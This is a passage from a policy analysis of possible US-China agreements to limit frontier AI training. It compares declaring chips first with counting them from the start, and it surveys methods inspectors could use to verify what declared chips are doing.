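Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a model of two rival countries. The countries can sustain cooperation as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from cooperating. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. Weak assurance is therefore easiest to accept at the beginning of the pause. In one example, cooperation holds until month 18.9, though the exact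 month depends on the assumptions used.

China's position is different because it has no lead to use up. If American companies secretly continued, they would get further ahead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, because restraint on one side alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Choussat and Khoja argue in response to this problem that AI companies are bad at keeping secrets. Staff move between firms, insiders are open to bribery and state hackers can get in, so if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon copy the results. That might reassure China somewhat, but it's an odd foundation for an agreement, and it would weaken if American companies improved their security.

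Governments may also keep renewing a temporary limit. A three-month limit could last three years, with governments still relying on spies and satellites that were only meant to monitor it briefly. In Gan's model, the monitoring would have to improve as computing power grew. The AI Futures Project adds that an international pause could leave a lot of compute unused, which developers could use to make very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. Defenders answer that the first agreement is only supposed to last until better verification is ready. The whole plan therefore depends on reaching the second agreement.

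### Premise 4: a working first agreement builds trust for the second

Once the first agreement was running, officials on both sides would know each other, inspectors would have some practice, and each government would have seen the other keep an inconvenient promise. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for early domestic action, which it thinks would set a precedent and teach institutions how to slow AI competently. It suggests this experience could later help with an international regime.

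*The Scramble* puts more weight on money and people. According to its author, fewer than 100 people work full time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI. An interim deal could multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand and bring in specialists from arms control and intelligence. A chip count that looks impractical now might then become a fairly routine proposal.

But if the first agreement appears to be working, governments could feel less urgency to accept a more intrusive one, and those with large uncounted stocks of chips might prefer to keep them uncounted. The first agreement could even damage trust. Suppose American intelligence suspects that a large Chinese site is training a banned model. China says the site is serving customers, and the agreement provides neither a right to inspect the site nor a chip inventory to compare it with. The two sides could then accuse each other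 of bad faith for months, with neither able to prove its case.

A defender of the two-stage plan could reply that such a dispute would show both governments why they needed to count chips, and that the verification programme would have better tools by then. This is plausible while the alarm that led to the first agreement is still recent. Neither *The Scramble* nor the Miotti and Wasil draft sets a deadline for the next agreement.

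## The case for declaring chips before limiting training

Governments could also declare their chips before agreeing to limit training. Each would tell the others roughly what AI hardware it has and which large training runs it is planning, and they would negotiate a ban only after some practice at checking these declarations. Nobody would give up much at first, since no company would have to stop a training run. If a government lies about its chips, the others may find out before they have limited their own training.

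### From a joint declaration to a ban in six stages

Scher and colleagues describe such a path in an appendix to their draft agreement. They call it a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation" and give no dates.

In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries begin tracking chips and AI research and make "limited declarations" of what they find, though the appendix doesn't specify how limited these would be.

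In stage two, the two governments exchange much more information. Once a year, they confidentially tell each other about their high-consequence AI systems, including what each system can do, what hardware it runs on, and where the data centres are and how much capacity they have. They do not share weights or algorithms. They also give notice before any training run or deployment above an agreed size. Other countries can voluntarily report how many large data centres and models they have.

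Negotiations on a training ban begin only in stage three, while the two countries test ways to confirm what chips are doing. The whole treaty takes effect in stage four. In the last two stages, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and eventually builds it safely.

The early declarations cover data centres and important systems. The full count of chips comes in stage four, together with the limit, so this isn't quite the two-stage agreement in reverse.

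In 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles a stage-two measure, without making any of the stage-one declarations. In mid-November, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

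The Slovenian newspaper Delo noted in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers would tame artificial intelligence") that no American federal law does this. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the necessary technical staff. A chip declaration would face the same problem, because a government can declare only what it knows, and the US government no longer requires companies to report their large clusters.

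### A registry that starts with six companies

Chipmakers and their customers already hold much of the missing information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes collecting it through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't accept international safeguards. Belfield would apply the same rule to large quantities of advanced AI chips, building up to it in four phases.

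The first phase gives every new chip a unique identifier and sets up a registry that tracks it from factory to data centre to destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough for a minimal version: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Governments in the scheme could also share aggregate figures about their data centres and large cloud computing jobs.

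In the second phase, the last recorded holder of a chip is responsible if it goes missing, and auditors make random checks. They don't need to check every chip, because a frontier training run takes so many. Suppose 10,000 of a million registered chips are missing. An auditor who tries to locate 300 registered chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. But random checks can't find a chip that was never registered.

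The third phase adds security features to the chips themselves. One confirms a chip's location by timing its response to a coded message, and another makes the chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a valid permit. Members do not withhold chips until the fourth phase, when they deny them to countries that refuse to follow an international agency's safety rules. Most countries would become subject to training restrictions through those rules, which they would have to follow to buy more chips.

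Belfield's plan builds on American and allied export controls, and he expects that the agency would probably form without China. Huawei isn't among the six companies, so the registry could record American chips sold to Chinese buyers but would leave out China's own production. Identifiers added at the factory also don't cover chips that have already left it. Belfield is not very worried about old chips because, he says, they fall behind within months or years, which makes them hard to stockpile. That's true for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but it's less reassuring if the concern is a fixed level of dangerous capability, which better algorithms let older chips reach later.

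### Warning without a cap

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, examines a bargain in which the United States and China would each have to declare any training run above an agreed amount of compute before it began. Neither country would accept a cap, so a declared run could be as large as the developer liked, provided that it was monitored.

Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A jointly run secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access if it found discrepancies. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences. Because the secretariat would check records against chip inventories, even this modest agreement would use some kind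 of chip count from the beginning.

In return, each side faces less risk of surprise. A government that fears a secret leap by its rival may respond with a crash programme of its own, even if there was no leap. Advance notice makes this less likely in either case. According to the article, the exchange makes sense if both countries expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency response would outweigh any gain from concealment.

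The bargain fails when the country in front thinks its lead could become permanent. The country behind would still like to be warned, but the leader would be giving away part of its advantage. A simple calculation suggests how little it takes. Let *p* be the probability that hiding a run secures a permanent advantage, *V* the value of that advantage to the leader, and *C* the cost of the crises that secrecy provokes. The leader prefers to declare only if

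*p* × *V* < *C*

If *V* is a thousand times *C*, a leader who sees more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent advantage will hide the run. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly could easily put *V* that high. But if they also think the winner might lose control of the system, a successful secret run may be worth very little, or worse than nothing.

After the September summit, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated that the United States was ahead by at least a year and perhaps as much as two. He was talking about cooperation with China in general and may not have had training declarations in mind, but the same reasoning would probably apply to them.

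### Preparations that need no treaty

Some of the work can begin without Chinese consent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made 23 recommendations in 2026 for managing the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Several would make an exchange of chip declarations easier to check, though IFP did not recommend the exchange itself. The Commerce Department's export control office would use chipmakers' customer information to maintain a registry of American AI chips. A proposed law, the Chip Security Act, would require chips to verify their location. Intelligence agencies would look for large, unreported foreign data centres, much as they track nuclear material to help international inspectors.

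Other recommendations concern tools for seeing what a chip is doing. A consortium of government and industry would pay for prototypes and coordinate construction of a data centre that outsiders can verify. IFP also wants a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements. Prizes would go to teams that cheat without being caught or prove that somebody else cheated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the consortium on the government side. IFP wants the center to receive at least $84 million a year, and Delo puts its present budget at $15 million.

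IFP would use the existing dialogue with China to discuss which verification tools the two countries might accept, and whether they would audit each other or bring in a third party. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how governments can turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check, using oversight, proof or infrastructure. It also considers how to develop verification tools that both countries trust, which seems important because Beijing would have little reason to trust a device that only Americans had designed and tested. Shih and colleagues say the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

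IFP's programme may also undermine itself. It would tighten export controls and take other steps that, in the best case, could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. IFP expects the extra time to give Washington more room for caution and more leverage in negotiations. If the War on the Rocks analysis is right, a longer lead could also make Washington less interested in reciprocal warning. Tighter controls also make an honest Chinese declaration more awkward, since it would have to include any smuggled chips.

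### What an early declaration is worth

A declaration that limits nothing is easy to make, and easy to falsify if nobody can check it. States have more reason to leave chips out if governments present the declaration as the first step towards a ban, because any chip a state omits now is one it might be able to use freely later. Even a state with no secret project could decide to under-report slightly to keep that option.

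A false declaration becomes harder to maintain over time. Under the annual disclosures in stage two of Scher and colleagues' scenario, a government that hid a data centre in the first year would have to leave it out of every later report. Its rival could compare each report with sales records, satellite images and the accounts of people who had worked there. Catching the lie then would be useful because the rival wouldn't yet have stopped any training in reliance on the false declaration. But a government that detects nothing for three years still can't be sure whether its rival is honest or has hidden its data centres well.

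A truthful declaration can still mislead if it covers only the chips on a country's own territory. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. China could declare every chip within its borders without mentioning the ones in Thailand. The countries that host rented chips would also have to report them, as would the cloud companies that know who is using them.

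Time is a bigger problem. Suppose the United States and China exchanged their first annual disclosures at the end of 2027 and wanted three rounds before negotiating limits. Negotiations would then start in 2030. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. A simple forecast by the evaluation group METR has more than 99% of AI research tasks automated by 2032. If the 2028 estimate is right, the systems that the limits were meant to prevent would exist before the talks began. Belfield thinks institutions like the one he proposes may take years or decades to build, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model rules for inspections thirteen years after its founding.

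Advance notice wouldn't stop a dangerous run in the meantime. It might provoke another one if Beijing learned that an American company was about to train a very large model and told its own companies to hurry. Although Scher and colleagues sketched the slow path, they warn that delay makes monitoring harder because chips spread and more suppliers learn to make them.

The main argument for declaring chips first is that information about existing chips gets harder to collect over time. Sellers still have recent sales records, and the people who installed the machines remember where they went. Once a training limit is in force, anyone with unreported chips has a reason to get rid of the records. Scher and colleagues want states to use intelligence and voluntary exchanges before any agreement takes effect, so that each has an independent idea of where the other's large clusters are.

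An early figure also gives inspectors something to calculate with later. The number of chips they should expect to find is

expected stock = declared baseline + deliveries since then − confirmed retirements

If a country declared a million H100-equivalents in 2027, received two million more by 2029 and scrapped 200,000, inspectors should find 2.8 million. If they found 100,000 fewer, they could ask the government to account for the missing chips. If they had started counting in 2029, they would have to reconstruct the first million from whatever records survived. This check works only if somebody tracks the deliveries, and it won't reveal chips that the government left out of the original declaration. A rival would need its own estimate from the same period to detect those.

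The US government could start compiling that estimate now from chipmakers' records and intelligence, and continue while diplomats negotiated a limit on training. Getting an early baseline is a good reason to start counting soon, but the limit on training doesn't have to wait for the count.

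## The case for counting chips in the first agreement

Governments could also start the limit and the count on the same day. Under the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025, large training runs would stop and states would begin listing their AI chips and opening them to inspection as soon as the agreement took effect. They don't think a limit on training would hold without the listing and inspection, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

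Most detailed proposals call for some information about chips. Seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations, but only the MIRI draft also requires states to gather their chips into monitored facilities.

### What a state would have to declare

The draft counts clusters rather than single chips. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s, so three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be enough. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or are linked by a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, so an owner can't escape the rule by spreading a cluster over several neighbouring buildings.

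Every covered cluster has to be in a facility the state has declared to the supervising body. Within 120 days, the state hands over a register of each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. The state then updates the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips has to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips stay on the register until the supervising body has certified their destruction, because otherwise a state could claim that any missing chip had broken.

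Owners keep their chips. A large data centre can stay where it is and keep running existing models while inspectors monitor it. The owner of a smaller cluster may have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. People with 16 H100-equivalents or fewer can keep them wherever they like, provided they don't link them into a larger cluster or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

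Scher and colleagues see gathering chips together as the only workable option short of destroying them, because today's chips lack the security features that would let inspectors monitor them remotely. They cite an estimate that good features of this kind would take two to five years to develop. Retrofitting existing chips might take another year or two, and only if someone was already tracking them. The technology that could eventually reduce the need for inspectors therefore also depends on counting the chips first.

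### Tracking new chips from the factory

The register would soon be out of date if new chips could reach buyers without inspectors knowing. Under the draft, inspectors track each new AI chip from fabrication of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to its installation in a declared cluster. A factory that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.

Members can normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking machines need the consent of both the United States and China, because a machine can make chips for many years while a chip is typically useful for only a few. States outside the agreement would normally get neither, which gives them a reason to join. The two governments could also cap annual production so that no member could stockpile large numbers of chips and then leave.

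Scher and colleagues consider all this quite feasible because so few companies make advanced chips, though they note that China is developing its own supply chain. If monitoring failed, their fallback would be to ban producing new AI chips. The world would then lose any useful work those chips could have done.

### From the first day to the second year

An appendix to the draft sets out how inspectors would bring existing clusters under monitoring, starting with the largest. On day 1, national officials and international staff would go to every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and make sure that nobody removes any chips. By day 10 they should have reached all clusters above 1,000, using sales records and interviews with people who build and maintain data centres, and by day 100 all those above 100. They would have up to two years to cover the remaining clusters, down to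 16.

This would be impossible without preparation. The appendix assumes that governments have already been monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents on their own territory, and have prepared buildings for relocated chips and trained the staff.

Monitoring starts with the largest clusters because they are the easiest to find, hold most of the chips and could complete a banned run soonest. The timetable still leaves gaps, since a cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run at the ban threshold in about 31 hours but isn't due for monitoring until day 10.

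Scher and colleagues expect to secure "the majority of chips" quickly but don't give a percentage. In their chart, they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size. The share of chips that inspectors reach early depends heavily on that factor. The table shows two possibilities, assuming for illustration that clusters range from 16 to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

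| Deadline | Clusters monitored by then | Share of chips if each tenfold step has a third as many clusters | Share of chips if each tenfold step has a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | 80% | 32% |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 94% | 56% |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 99% | 81% |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 100% | 100% |

The data behind the chart are too incomplete to show which column is closer to the truth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the source of the data, estimates that its dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It also leaves out any system that had less than 1% of the leading system's performance when it began operating. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, so a new system needed roughly 2,000 to be included. Recent clusters in the lower part of the timetable are therefore missing. Inspectors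 would probably reach most chips within a few months, but it is much less certain that they would do so on the first day.

The draft also contradicts itself on the final deadline. Its article on consolidation gives states 120 days to find, list and gather every covered cluster, whereas the appendix allows two years for the smallest. Even if owners reported their clusters within the first few months and inspectors spent the remaining time looking for unreported ones, the deadlines would still conflict, because the article also requires the chips to be moved within 120 days. Negotiators of a real treaty would have to choose one deadline.

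All these stages belong to one agreement, so a state that signs has already agreed to declare even its smallest covered cluster by a known deadline. Under a two-stage plan, it would stop training first and decide later whether to declare anything. Scher and colleagues worry that even a staggered timetable gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. A gap of several years between two agreements would give them far more opportunity to do so.

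### Why a later count might never happen

The two governments would distrust each other from early on. The United States has reason to doubt any Chinese figure, because Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Beijing may not know where all of them are. A register wouldn't remove this doubt, but it would give inspectors something definite to check. If it listed 12,000 chips in a building, they could go there and count them. By repeating this at other sites, they could gradually learn whether the other government's figures were reliable, though they would still have to search for clusters it had left out.

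If an agreement tracked only new chips, the existing ones could still carry out the same training runs, even once tracked chips made up nearly all of the total. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reports a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, which would reduce today's stock to a tenth of the total. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at about 20 million frontier AI chips. One per cent of that is 200,000 chips, as many as Colossus used.

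Chips wear out, so a country that can't buy replacements will see its stock shrink. MIRI makes this point in a follow-up about countries that refuse to join. A supporter of the two-stage plan could apply the same reasoning to uncounted chips inside member states, but those stocks would shrink only if the first agreement controlled new production. Even then, the decline would take years, and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime.

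Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on chip production, which might work without a count of existing chips. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades. Governments would close the chip factories and could leave existing chips alone, and rivals could easily confirm that the factories had stopped. But the plan assumes that the hardware needed for dangerous AI doesn't exist yet. That was already uncertain in 2025, and it becomes less likely with every large data centre that opens.

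A limit on training also makes hidden chips more valuable. While everyone is training, a secret cluster of 50,000 chips probably isn't the most advanced project. Once the known laboratories have stopped, that cluster could be the only project still making progress. A government that had one would therefore have more reason to resist a count after the first agreement than before it. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run facilities probably didn't exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood what was at stake. If so, governments would have less to reveal in an early count than in a later one.

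Each government also has the most leverage before it signs, when it can refuse to stop its own training unless the other declares its chips. Afterwards it can only threaten to start training again, which would destroy the limit it wanted. Under the MIRI draft, amendments need the consent of both the United States and China, so if the first agreement left out the chip count, either government could block it permanently.

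Other parts of the draft also depend on the register. A state that wants to leave the agreement has to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. Nobody could confirm that it had done so without knowing how many clusters it had.

The training limit and the chip count don't have to be in the same document. Scher and colleagues think separate agreements would probably cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. Their argument requires only that both obligations bind states at the same time.

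### Military sites, cost and slow talks

Armies and intelligence agencies have data centres that easily exceed 16 H100-equivalents, some of them for work unrelated to AI. These organisations may not want any outside monitoring. The draft doesn't exempt them, but it allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that other states may find such differences unfair.

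If one government suspects that another has left a cluster off the register, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected state then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own military base. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, left the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. The newer rule is probably easier for the two governments to accept, but it weakens the check on anything they leave off the register. Scher and colleagues rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers to make up for some of this, and a veto would itself look very suspicious.

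Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would burden industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and give up the American lead in AI. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. To help smaller countries, MIRI suggests that rich members should share the expense, and that the United States and China should do much of the early monitoring, when it costs most.

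Negotiations could take a long time. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent talks. Their draft also leaves important details, including the precise definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring factories, to annexes that nobody has written. Technology is less of an obstacle. Barnett and colleagues see no technical hurdles to tracking chips through manufacturers' shipments or to inspecting data centres periodically, although gathering chips into declared sites would take significant effort.

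The most serious risk is that demanding the whole package produces no agreement at all. Scher and colleagues admit that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a public movement could change leaders' minds quickly. But MIRI no longer seems very attached to adopting everything at once. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had advised against smaller first steps that let AI research continue, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. The 2026 *Summary* says that MIRI doesn't expect governments to go straight to the full draft, and presents the gradual path in Scher and colleagues' hypothetical scenario as plausible.

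This answer should satisfy leaders who believe that AI could kill everyone, since letting a foreign inspector into a data centre is a small concession by comparison. Leaders who are only partly convinced are the most likely to prefer a two-stage plan, and they may well refuse an agreement that includes chip counting from the start.

Both governments might still accept a smaller request. The first agreement could cover new chip production and only existing clusters with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies can probably locate most of these clusters already, and companies are likely to own most of them, since Pilz and colleagues found that companies held about 80% of the capacity in their data in 2025. Inspectors could leave the long search for small clusters until later. A state could still hide many chips in clusters below the cut-off, and it might split up larger clusters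 to do so. But both governments would have accepted some counting while each could still refuse to stop training.

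## How inspectors would check what declared chips are doing

Suppose a government opens a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents to foreign inspectors and says the chips only run finished models for customers. Checking that claim is called use verification. A first-stage agreement would need use verification at every site it covered, even if nobody counted the country's other chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, break the problem into four questions: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. Inspectors can't answer the last question by visiting a known data centre.

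The other answers fit together as a kind of bookkeeping, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what every chip did. Inspectors check the entries, then ask whether the work they can't account for would be enough for a banned run:

unexplained operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × time × unverified share

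If inspectors can't account for 10% of the work at this site, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the unexplained work could reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. It would take 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ban threshold in the published drafts, so inspectors could use much rougher checks with a high threshold.

The table lists the main ways to shrink the unexplained share. It draws on these two reports, experiments from 2026, and the readiness ratings for 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

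| Method | What it shows | What else it exposes | Works on existing chips? | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the operator says the chips did | Customers and projects | Yes | In daily use for billing |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Code, data and weights, unless a secure shared facility does the re-run | Yes | Research methods; shared facility still to be built |
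| Power sensors | Whether chips seem to be training | Little at building level, perhaps more at chip level | Yes | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | The traffic itself, unless vetted devices analyse or encode it | Partly | Designs |
| Bandwidth limits | Nothing directly, but they keep groups of chips from training together | Very little | Yes, with minor changes | Probably buildable with current technology |
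| On-chip attestation | Which code and data a chip used | Little, if the security holds | Mostly no | Years of development needed |
| Resident inspectors | How many chips there are and whether anyone moves them | Whatever the inspectors see and hear | Yes | Ready |

### Logs and re-runs

For billing, cloud companies already record which chips a customer used, for how long and with what network connections. But each company's records cover only its own machines, and a foreign government has no particular reason to believe them.

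In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to test such records. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random, collect their snapshots and ask for the matching transcripts. They would then repeat parts of the training to check whether the training described in the transcript produced the snapshot. A snapshot without a valid transcript would point to a hidden run. To protect trade secrets, the developer would hand over only hashes, short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents, and the two sides would repeat the training together under secure conditions.

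Shavit presented this as a set of open problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already gone on sale, many without the security features the scheme needed, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. The scheme therefore also tracked new chips through the supply chain, so nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

Later researchers found that rounding makes it harder to check training by repeating it. Chips round the result of every addition, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how these differences build up over a training run until an honest re-run no longer matches the original exactly. In *OVIG* (2026), an auditor repeats selected updates to the weights and accepts small differences, up to a limit set by experiment. Cryptographic proofs could give stronger guarantees, but they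 still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

Checking chips that run finished models looks close to a solved problem. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that an auditor who knows the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled together can usually reproduce the output down to the last bit, so an operator could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. The operator has to log only one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip. These findings matter for a first agreement because most of the sites it covers would presumably claim to be running finished models.

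As with the search for missing chips, inspectors could check a random sample, re-running some of the declared work rather than all of it. If 5% of the entries were false and a re-run always exposed a false one, re-running 60 random entries would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might be able to fake some results, so inspectors would need further tests.

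Re-running also needs a building that both sides trust. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, while the other side controls what leaves the room, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". Even a perfect re-run confirms only the work in the log. To learn whether the chips did anything else, inspectors have to measure them.

### Power draw

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks the cycle from a meter on the facility's supply, even as its pace drifts. A simple meter that takes two readings a second is enough. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried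 to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

They also tested eight kinds of disguise. The most successful hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, this disguise also meant the developer needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to get the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power readings came from a mathematical model of a data centre, and the method would also flag other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm.

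Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it trained and ran 17 language models and performed 25 non-AI tasks. Their software distinguished training, running models and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models missing from its training data. When they disguised training in four ways, the software detected at least 99% of it under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the trace of a weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%.

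Both of these methods look for signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors wouldn't need to guess how someone might cheat. In a test on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

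At that rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off many sensors at once, but Kimpson's test on a single chip can't show how well that would work. The method also depends on the recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording causes constant alarms, which alert inspectors to the mistake, but if somebody has tampered with the recording, the monitor can miss training without raising an alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording very closely.

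Power readings contain no code or customer data, but they carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. A government might reasonably accept a meter that takes infrequent readings for the whole building but refuse probes that take rapid readings from every chip.

### Network traffic and bandwidth

Inspectors could also record a random sample of the data that passes between servers or chips and compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think this could provide strong evidence, but capturing all the traffic between chips would require redesigning networking hardware that manufacturers keep secret. The operator would also have to share the keys to any encrypted data.

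*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping the data centre's connection to the outside world instead of the links between chips. A device there would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out, and inspectors could later ask the operator to show that the declared work matched this traffic. Inspectors would see much less of the site's internal activity this way, but one connection is far easier to guard than thousands.

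Limiting the traffic may be simpler than reading it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips in a group keep their fast links to each other, but the group's outside connection can carry little more than text, which is enough to serve customers. Training across groups requires exchanging updates to the model's weights, and these updates are vastly larger than text. For a model with 100 billion weights, one uncompressed update at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at one megabyte per second would take more than two days, and training needs many updates.

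Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But better methods of training across many sites would weaken the limit, which also doesn't restrict training inside a group. A group of 128 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so a threshold as low as MIRI's would require smaller groups or additional checks. The same group would need almost 250 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

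The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website would let inspectors restrict bandwidth, chip speed and the number formats that chips can use. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Switching off works on any chip, but the owner loses all use of it. A less restrictive long-term option, as in the hardwired pause, is a chip that can run models but not train them. MIRI notes that companies such as Groq already sell chips specialised for running models. These would probably be poor at training, but a determined state might still train models on them.

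### Chips that vouch for themselves

With on-chip attestation, a chip would sign a certificate of the code and data it had used to produce a model. In principle, this would give inspectors a clearer view than any other method, because they would not have to infer from outside what the chip had done. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced some of the necessary security features.

Neither government could rely on the chips' own security features. Baker and colleagues list several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke the security features of leading companies' chips, and an intelligence agency would have far more resources. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

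Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely count their own operations, and another four years before enough of them are in use. If work started in 2026, that point would come in late 2031 at the earliest. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a separate secure processor that technicians could attach to existing chips, and think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for hardware-based checks between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

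### Inspectors, and how ready the whole system is

Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and interview staff almost immediately if a government let them in. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed use on-site inspectors, and five use tamper-proof cameras. Four rely on checks built into chips, and only three rely on re-running declared work.

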